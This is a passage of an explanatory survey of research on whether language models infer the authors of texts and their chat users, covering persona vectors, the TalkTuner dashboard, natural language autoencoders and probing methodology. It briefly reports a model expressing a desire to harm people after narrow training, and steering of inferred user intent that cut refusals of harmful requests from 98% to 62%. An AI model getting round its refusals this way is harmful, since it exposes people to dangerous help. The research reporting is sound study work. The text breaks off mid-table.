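*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tests the theory more directly. No source on the internet is right about everything, so a model that tracked only individual authors would have no general notion of truth. Joshi and colleagues propose that truthful sources resemble one another, perhaps in formality or in the facts they accept, and that models learn this group, which the paper calls a persona.

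Joshi and colleagues first gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early open chat model, and trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. The best layer reached an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of about 65%, which is above chance. They think the probe probably detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. This is weak evidence that the model infers an author, because a loaded question could elicit a bad answer by simple association.

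They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers, untruthful answers or ordinary trivia, and tested it on unrelated questions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
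| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

A model can't work out whether one day's weather reflects the climate from learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, so training must have changed something more general than its knowledge of particular facts. The change might partly be a habit of contradicting the question. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On the separate set, the improvement after truthful training is well within the margin of error of about 10 points, though the drop after untruthful training is not.

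Their last experiment, on invented arithmetic, is the most informative. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. They trained small transformers on equations that each began with a token naming the agent who wrote it. Some agents appeared with only three of the operators, and they then tested how the networks completed those agents' equations for the fourth.

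When the training data included a group of agents who were truthful about everything, the network predicted that a new agent who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the same agent would be wrong on the fourth, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator. So the network predicted what an agent would say on a topic the agent had not yet raised, based on the agent's resemblance to agents in the training data. This supports the idea that models group authors, but it is not evidence that the network inferred what a generally reliable agent would say. The token also named the agent, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so the network never had to infer an author from text.

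### The characters that chat models play

Most research in this tradition now concerns the assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, credit Andreas among others for the idea that a base model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They write that continuing a story requires modeling its characters' beliefs and desires and the story's "implicit author".

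Several interpretability results fit this account. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Steering a model along one of these vectors produces the corresponding trait, and prompts and training data that encourage the trait shift activations in the same direction. They also describe a "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o. This feature controls much of the misbehaviour that some kinds of narrow training cause, and it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary training text.

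Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open chat models to play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations over its responses in each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the evaluators and consultants. When Lu and colleagues ran the responses through the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same dimensions, so the model must have learned these distinctions from ordinary text.

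The persona studies bear on inferred writers because a base model plays a character the same way it predicts an author, by continuing the text in the voice of whoever has produced it so far. The studies are decent evidence for Andreas's second claim, that a representation of the speaker affects what comes next. They are much weaker evidence for the first, because the researchers usually choose the character through a prompt or training, and because bards and consultants differ far more in wording than, say, two essayists of different ages.

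They are even weaker evidence about how a chatbot represents its user, because the model could represent the Assistant in detail and the user only roughly.

Current models can infer who wrote a text when asked. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 recent papers on computational linguistics, and it named at least one co-author for 76% of them. When they gave it only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem, it named one for 53%. With five keywords, it named one for 12%. The full text supplies more detail about the topic as well as more of the author's style, so style alone doesn't explain the difference. The result also doesn't show that the model makes such inferences when nobody asks.

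### Correlated habits, or beliefs and goals

One objection is that none of this requires beliefs or goals. People who write about chemtrails tend to distrust vaccines. A model that has learned such correlations will carry an attitude from one topic to another, as Joshi and colleagues observed, even if it represents only which ways of talking go together.

The two accounts are hard to separate in the case of political opinion. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models to write as each of 552 US politicians and trained probes to predict the politicians' voting records on a left–right scale. Without retraining, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Steering along the probes' directions shifted the models' statements on all nine policy issues tested.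 One internal variable thus affects what the models say about guns, abortion and the climate, as an inferred set of beliefs should. But American opinions on these issues are so strongly correlated that a single left–right score would have the same effect. The prompts also named the speaker, so the models did not have to infer who was speaking.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used training data with no authors. Each sequence contained two factual statements, either both true or both filled in at random. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, it also developed a linear direction separating true sequences from false ones, and became less confident in the second fact when the first was false. Llama-3-8B, a larger model, behaved similarly. The correct answer in a factual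 sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering the model towards "true" partly reversed the effect.

So a model can learn a general truth variable just because true statements occur near other true statements. This undermines the argument that such a variable is evidence of modeling agents, but it doesn't show that the variable only tracks style. The invented sequences contained no stylistic cues, and the network had to compare each statement with facts it had stored. It inferred a hidden property of the passage, rather than of a person.

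Some newer evidence better fits the view that models represent a particular speaker with particular beliefs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3's representations that separated factual from non-factual answers, then replayed conversations in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious or to be a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the direction reversed, so that false answers were classified as factual. For basic science questions, the direction stayed roughly the same. A single variable for "unreliable text" should have affected both kinds of question. The effect was much weaker when the context was a science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction, which suggests that the effect depends on the role the model is playing.

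Andreas can also reply that the objection sets too high a standard. In his theory, a belief is whatever part of the model's state carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but predicts what the agent does. If a cluster of habits meets these definitions, it is a belief or a desire in the only sense he intends. This is fair, but it commits him to more than a cluster of habits, because beliefs and desires have to vary separately. The sentiment number in the Amazon model doesn't separate them, since "negative" covers both thinking that a product is bad and wanting to warn people about it.

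The best evidence that models respond to motives comes from training. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model learned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests and then began expressing a desire to harm people. Training on essentially the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The habit is the same in both cases, but only writing insecure code unasked suggests malice. Someone who attributes the model's behavior to habits rather than motives could answer that requested and unrequested flaws also appear alongside different text in the training data, so sufficiently context-sensitive correlations would explain the difference.

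An experimenter would have to change what a document's author has learned, while leaving the author's wishes alone, to separate the accounts. Suppose a reviewer who wants a quiet vacuum cleaner discovers halfway through the review that a loose screw was causing the noise. If the model represents an agent, its predictions about the machine should improve while the reviewer's wish for quiet stays the same. None of the experiments described here changed an author's knowledge and checked the author's wishes, or the reverse.

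## The view that chatbots keep a model of their user

A chatbot's user is also a writer, and a good reply often depends on who is asking. In 2023 Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, of Harvard and Google, suggested that a chatbot might have an internal "user model" and that a dashboard could display it. A year later they and their colleagues built such a dashboard, TalkTuner, which they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It shows probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, and it lets the user change the estimates.

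The view behind TalkTuner is that the chatbot's replies depend on an estimate of the person, which is a stronger claim than that these attributes are decodable. If it is right, the same question should get a different answer when the estimate changes. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 2023 model far weaker than current chatbots. Garg later compared their probes with word counts.

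### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Chen and colleagues could not find real chats labelled with users' demographics, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations with invented users. A typical instruction specified a male user and added "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." This produced 2,400 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. When GPT-4 classified the finished conversations, its labels matched the assigned ones in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Most age mismatches were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. GPT-4 could not reliably classify education unless the user stated it.

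The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe, which differ in where they read the model. For a reading probe, the researchers add an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and take the activation at its final token. A control probe uses the activation at the end of the user's message, with nothing added. The dashboard displays the reading probes' outputs and steers with the control probes' directions. (Control probes have nothing to do with control tasks.)

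| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Reading probe, accuracy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probe, accuracy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reading probe, steering success | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Control probe, steering success | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were generally more accurate in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. The increase suggests that the network makes the information easier to read in later layers, but Garg's word counts did nearly as well on these conversations.

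The probes were much more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions. When the researchers asked Llama-2-Chat for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations and gave the right answer in 10%. It was right in 86% when they made it begin its answer with "I think the gender of this user is". In one example, the middle layers already favoured the correct word, and the last two layers replaced it with a refusal. So the model can compute a guess that it has learned not to state.

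### Steering the replies

To find out whether the replies depend on such guesses, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might vary with it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" The model answered each question twice, steered once towards "female" and once towards "male", for instance. To steer it, they added the probe's direction to the newest token's activations in layers 20 to 29 at every step of the reply. GPT-4 then read both answers and chose the one aimed more at, say, a female user, which it would get right half the time by chance.

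When the researchers steered with the control probes' directions, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. With the reading probes' directions, it chose correctly on 80% to 93%, although the researchers moved the activations equally far. The reading probes were therefore worse for steering, even though they read the attributes more accurately. The difference is only 12 questions out of 120, but the control probes did better on all four attributes.

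When a user asked for car recommendations, steering towards "upper class" with the reading probe made the chatbot suggest luxury brands, but it kept its usual greeting. Steering with the control probe also changed the greeting, to "Good day to you, sir/madam!" Stronger steering along the control direction led the model to recommend more expensive cars and New York apartments.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that the control probes learned from activations the model was about to use for many kinds of requests, whereas the reading probes learned from activations used only to name an attribute. The second is that the reading probe's direction may separate the groups well, but shifting activations along it may produce ones the model doesn't normally produce, which later layers process less well. On either explanation, the direction that best predicts an attribute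 can differ from the one that most affects the reply.

In the best-known example, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii, and the chatbot suggested direct or connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights from Boston. Steering clearly changed the content of the answer and not just its tone, but not in the way a sensible belief about the user would. A travel agent who thought a customer was poor might recommend the cheaper connecting flight, but would have no reason to deny that direct flights exist. The steering direction apparently affects the model's claims about airlines as well as its assumptions about the user, and GPT-4's comparison of paired answers can't separate these effects. More generally, steering is limited as evidence because a strong enough push can cause behaviour that the model would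 never show without it.

### Nineteen people at the dashboard

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

The 78% is weaker evidence than it seems because the participants were so alike. All 19 had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which is a single category on the dashboard. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about everyone's age and education and about the gender of 58% of them, an average of 86% across the three attributes. The readings also became more accurate during the conversation, which is better evidence that they responded to the users,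 but this happened mainly for the men.

Six of the women had conversations of more than four turns, and the dashboard classified three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and the third had written "I don't own any dresses". Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to establish a difference between men and women. The errors follow stereotypes, which could reflect either a crude belief about people or a simple response to the wording.

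One man asked for outfit advice without mentioning his gender. The dashboard showed him as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the user but matched how the chatbot treated them. These cases are valuable as possible examples of misrepresentation in Harding's sense, since the model apparently made the same error as the probe. However, the man's words may have led separately to the probe's reading and to the suggestion of dresses, without the model estimating his gender.

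Harding's test would be to correct the setting and see whether the replies improve, but it is hard to say what counts as an improvement. One woman said she got better answers after setting her gender to male, so a better answer is not a reliable sign of a more accurate user model.

### A world model or a word model

In their October 2024 talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether a chatbot has "a world model or a word model" of its user. They had noticed that ChatGPT, in a Portuguese conversation, addressed the user with masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Mentioning the dress might have changed an estimate of the user's gender, or the word "dress" might just have made feminine endings more likely.

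Viégas and Wattenberg compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". Both sentences contain the name of an expensive car, but only the first suggests that the user is rich. They repeated the comparison with a list of brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce and plotted the probe's prediction of the user's socioeconomic status for each. They took the result as evidence that the probe captures something about users, not just about their words.

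The list of brands makes this a better control than a single pair of sentences would. A classifier that only counts words gives each sentence a score of the form

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{opening}} + b_{\text{brand}}$$

where $a$ depends on the opening words and $b$ on the brand. Changing the opening from "I have" to "George told me his friend has" moves every score by the same amount. The difference between a Rolls-Royce and a Kia stays at $b_{\text{Rolls-Royce}} - b_{\text{Kia}}$ in both versions. If the predicted status rises with the price of the car for "I have" but not for George's friend, the probe must be reading something that combines the owner with the car. (The comparison should use scores, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves whatever the brand.)

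The test rules out the explanation that the word "Rolls-Royce" alone triggers a "rich" reading, but not every explanation based on wording. A classifier that counts longer runs of words could learn "I have a Ferrari" as a unit if its training data contained such phrases. A model could also apply a narrow rule that counts possessions when the owner is "I", without estimating anyone's wealth.

Viégas and Wattenberg also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", which is a good test of that narrow rule. The rule treats a father like George's friend, because neither is "I". Someone estimating the user's status would treat the two differently, because people with rich fathers tend to be well off.

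Even a perfect result on these sentences would show only how the probe reads one attribute from a single message. The talk then turns to steering and the flights to Hawaii to connect that reading to the chatbot's replies.

### Whether the question creates the answer

An obvious objection to the reading probes is that the added sentence prompts the model for the attribute they detect. After "I think the age of this user is", the natural next word is an age. A model that had not inferred the user's age earlier in the conversation could infer it from the text at that point. The probe would then show only that the model can guess an age when prompted, which nobody disputes.

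Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make a similar point about follow-up questions in general. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they say that a question lets the model combine clues it had not combined while writing its reply.

The control probes largely answer this objection for the role-played conversations. They read the model at the end of the user's message, before any mention of an age, and still scored 0.91 to 0.96, so the added sentence did not create what they detect. Their directions also had more influence on the replies.

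The evidence is weaker for human writing. Without retraining the probes, Chen and colleagues gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known from their profiles. The reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where chance is 0.50. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probe did worse because the role-played conversations had not included this kind of request, while the reading probe's task stayed the same. Llama-2-Chat may also have inferred these writers' genders properly only when the added sentence prompted it to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

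The objection therefore applies to the dashboard's 78%, which came from reading probes, but much less to the case of the man who was offered dresses, because the chatbot wrote that advice in reply to his own message.

### User models from other chatbots and real conversations

Later researchers have moved to newer models and tried to study users who don't state their attributes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four open models, using synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race or class. The probes also worked on indirect cues such as names. This is some evidence that the probes don't just detect memorised phrases, because "I'm a woman" shares no words with a first name. But a model can associate a name with a gender without modelling anybody. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti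 also report that the associations affect the careers and activities the models recommend.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a more ambitious successor, starts from the chatbot's own guesses about its users. The researchers took about 27,000 real conversations, added 31,000 adversarial prompts, and had three open models answer multiple-choice questions about each user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including income, mood and whether the user meant harm. The researchers then trained two small linear maps on each model. One compresses the activation at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. The other adds those numbers to the activations of a second copy of the model. This copy receives a question about the user but not the conversation, so all its information about a particular user must come from the 128 numbers. Training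 adjusts both maps until the second copy's answers match the original's.

This method also raised doubts about probes like TalkTuner's. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, where probes trained on real conversations scored at least 0.70. Part of the drop may be because the correct answer for real conversations was the model's own guess about the user rather than a stated fact. Still, a probe can be nearly perfect on prompts with explicit cues yet be a poor guide to what a model assumes in an ordinary chat.

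Steering through the 128 numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for steering the activations directly and 13% for a random direction of the same size. It also changed 37% of answers about the other attributes. Holmov and colleagues trained the maps to influence almost exactly this kind of answer, so the effect on other behaviour is more informative. Pushing the user's inferred intent towards "benign" cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while changing the inferred gender had no more effect than a random push.

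Holmov and colleagues conclude that the model refuses partly because of who it believes the user is. That is plausible, but their results also suggest another explanation. The direction for harmful intent was nearly the same as the directions for hostility, distrust of AI and intolerance of errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical directions). A single direction covering all four could measure how hostile or dangerous the conversation sounds, and a chatbot could use that measure to decide whether to refuse without modelling the user.

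### What natural language autoencoders surface about users

Unlike all these methods, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the attributes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to turn a single activation into a few lines of text, and another to turn the text back into an activation. The reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Because researchers don't ask about the user, this method mostly avoids the objection to the reading probes.

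For three Claude models, the resulting descriptions often mentioned traits that the conversation implied, such as the user's gender or occupation, and became more informative as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on the same tests, so the results don't show that the activations hold anything beyond the wording. The describing model could also make its own inferences, such as writing "older user" when the activation preserved only "grandson" and "knee". The descriptions also contain false details, sometimes including invented quotations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers therefore read them for themes and try to confirm what they find by other means.

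Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one conversation, even before the user mentioned vodka, the descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different foreign language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language.

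These examples rewarded the model for guessing where a message came from, because the original language determined the correct reply. One would expect a model trained this way to learn to infer a hidden source. But it could earn the same reward by linking traces of translation directly to the language of the reply. The checks show that the descriptions predicted the behaviour and that "vodka" wasn't the cause, but not that the model switched to Russian because it had inferred a Russian speaker.

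Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran causal tests elsewhere. They edited a description, converted the old and new versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in this way altered the rhyme of a couplet about half the time, and changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model more likely to give the odd number a user had requested. They did not report such an edit for any user trait.

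Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to authors rather than users. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the age group of bloggers and the native language of people who wrote essays in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model answered more accurately from a few descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations therefore contained information about the writers that it could not, or would not, report after reading the text. The text also contained this information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone.

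Better autoencoders did not improve the age results, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations hold limited information about age. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change what the model did.

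## The view that probes read the text rather than a model of its author

A sceptic can accept every probe accuracy reported so far and still deny that the model infers an author. The sceptic argues that activations are computed from the text, so they can't hold more information about the author than the text does. A network that only kept track of words would also let a probe recover the author's age or gender, so probes should be accurate whether or not the model infers an author.

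### Why activations cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the point about information precise. They had grammar in mind, but the argument applies to any property. Let $T$ be the property, $S$ the text and $R$ the activations. The mutual information between the property and the text is the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the property:

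$$I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a writer is equally likely to be under or over forty, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. If the best possible reader of an essay would still have 0.3 bits of uncertainty on average, the essay carries 0.7 bits about the writer's age group. The model computes $R$ from $S$ and has no other access to this writer, so the data-processing inequality applies:

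$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

The activations therefore carry at most 0.7 bits of information about the author. Pimentel and colleagues add that two different texts will almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, then, one could reconstruct the text from the activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information about the author as the text does.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a network that infers an author from one that doesn't, because drawing a conclusion from evidence never adds information about the case. A reader who sees "colour" and concludes that the writer probably belongs to a group that uses that spelling has computed that probability from the text. A network that stored the probability and a network that stored the word would both satisfy the inequality. Telling them apart requires knowing what form the information takes and how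 easily the rest of the network can use it. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and admit that they have no rigorous definition of it.

The sceptic's case therefore depends on the claim that a network that only tracks words could produce similar probe results. Such a network could have an activation that records how often each word in the vocabulary has appeared, without inferring anything about the user. A linear probe on this activation would be a word-counting classifier, because it would multiply each count by a weight and add up the results. Garg's classifiers, which were roughly of this kind, did about as well as the published probes on the role-played conversations behind the TalkTuner dashboard, so a network with no model of its user could have produced similar results.

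### Properties that the training task did not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that training does not reliably make a network discard information it doesn't need, at least when the network is small. So a property can survive in such a network's activations even if the network doesn't need it.

They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Verb tense could help with that task, since "she left" doesn't imply "she is leaving", so they selected 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network trained on them. The researchers then froze the network and trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe's training and test sentences used different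 verbs, so it could not succeed by memorising verbs.

On one typical network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, where chance is 50%. When the same network had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, in which tense did vary, the probe was 82.9% accurate. Probing for whether the subject was singular or plural gave similar results under the two conditions, 78.8% and 79.5% respectively.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to between 63% and 64%, but it was again almost the same whether or not tense could help with the training task.

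They also built an artificial task in which earlier training could play no part. The network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to judge whether they began with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, independently of the right answer. A probe could still detect the *c* considerably better than chance. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this information, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant details when they have the capacity.

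Current language models have a great deal of capacity, but the sceptic's argument is weaker for base models because they are trained to predict text. Information about the writer can help with that, so a writer's age is not irrelevant to a base model in the way that *c* was to these networks. The experiments apply more directly to chat models. A chat model could still encode its user's age because its base model did, without using it, just as the inference networks kept tense from their trained word vectors.

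Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe can detect a correlate of a property but can't show what that correlate is or whether the network relies on it. They suggest that failing to decode a property may be more informative than succeeding.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well because it has learned the task by itself. Given enough labelled examples, a powerful classifier may need nothing from the activations except the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve like this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word with one of 45 tags such as "plural noun". Their procedure has five steps:

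1. Train a probe to predict the part of speech of each word from its activation, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
2. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. "Dog" might become a preposition and "ran" an adjective.
3. Give every occurrence of the word its random tag, in the training sentences and in the test sentences.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the random tags, and measure its accuracy.
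5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the word's tag.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
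| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag real parts of speech almost equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the capacity to memorise and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

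Selectivity can also distinguish networks on which a probe is about equally accurate. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's vectors for single words but replaced the layers that combine them with untrained layers with random weights. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this network, with a selectivity of 20.6, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network, and that in ELMo it had to use something that training had produced.

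Pimentel and colleagues reject this reasoning. A probe that learns to tag words from activations has shown that the activations contain the information, and in their view there is no further question of whether the probe "really" found it or just learned the task. Each probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the information in the activations:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The last term is the probe's average loss on new data. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

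They also think control tasks imitate language poorly. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity then favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

They instead remove the context from each activation and measure how much information disappears. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it provided more in all eleven, but at most 12% more.

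In the other six languages, the estimated benefit of context was negative. This is impossible under the data-processing inequality, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. With that explanation, they concede a good deal to Hewitt and Liang. If real probes can miss information that is certainly there, their accuracy depends on how accessible the information is and what the probe can do with it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) sensibly recommends considering accuracy and complexity together, because either one is easy to game by itself.

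### Random labels for whole authors

Researchers could adapt control tasks to author attributes by assigning random labels to authors rather than to words. For example, a researcher with 20 posts from each of 500 bloggers could toss a coin for each blogger to label all of that blogger's posts "A" or "B". She would then train a probe on 15 of each blogger's posts and test it on the other five.

If the probe gets 90% of the random labels right in the control task, it has learned to recognise individual bloggers, perhaps from a favourite topic or a habitual sign-off. It could then do well on real ages in the same way, by recognising one blogger's posts and outputting her memorised age, 58, which would be a serious problem with the experiment.

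The usual remedy is to test the probe only on bloggers who are not in its training data. The control labels are assigned by coin toss, so they can't be predicted from a new blogger's writing, and every probe will score about 50% on the control task. Selectivity is then the probe's accuracy on the real attribute minus chance, which the researcher could calculate without running the control.

In both designs, the control task can show whether the probe is memorising, but not whether it is relying on cues in the wording. Older bloggers use the word "grandson" more than younger ones, including bloggers the probe has never encountered, but bloggers randomly labelled "A" don't use it more than those labelled "B". A classifier that only counts words will therefore predict real ages but not random labels, just as a probe reading a model of the author would.

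Each conversation in the dashboard data has its own invented user, so random labels would be unlearnable, and a probe for gender would score about 0.50 on them. The better of the two published probes would therefore have a selectivity of about 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 for gender, and a word counter would have 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested a probe that had to identify which of ten emotions a text described. The probe scored 63.6%, 9 percentage points more than a classifier that used word counts and had no access to the model (54.6%). If shuffling the training labels were the only control, 53 points of the probe's accuracy would seem to reflect the model's representation of emotion, because the probe scored 10.6% with shuffled labels, close to the 10% expected by chance.

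### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes a way to take the wording into account. Before looking at any probe scores, the researcher specifies the target $T$, the full input $I$ and a restricted description of the input, $O$, such as a list of word counts. The floor is the accuracy of the best prediction from $O$, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the best prediction from $I$. For a numerical target, both are shares of the target's variance:

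$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The headroom, $\Delta$, is the ceiling minus the floor. If a probe on the activations explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, the fraction of the headroom it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\Delta}$$

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and a value of 1 means it does as well as possible. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

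Headroom can disappear because the wording makes the target obvious, which raises the floor to the ceiling. It can also disappear because the text reveals too little about the target, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. A page of algebra, for example, reveals little about its writer's age. In either case, a probe's score can't show that the model inferred anything.

Garg checked the method on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. The transformers had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies, and the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly. When the individual studies became noisier, a probe's score for a key quantity in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The drop reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation in the network. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered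 about the same fraction of the headroom (0.78 before and 0.82 after).

Real users reveal less about themselves than role-played ones, so a probe may do worse on real conversations even if the model is just as good at inferring attributes from the evidence it gets. A drop like the one Holmov and colleagues found on real conversations is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the highest accuracy possible on each kind of data.

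### The dashboard conversations re-examined

As a baseline for the TalkTuner probes, Garg trained a linear classifier on counts of the single words, word pairs and two- to four-letter sequences in each conversation, giving more weight to the rarer ones. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the accuracies that Chen and colleagues published for their reading probes, applied after a prompt about the user, and their control probes, applied at the end of the user's own message.

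| | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor with a new text generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
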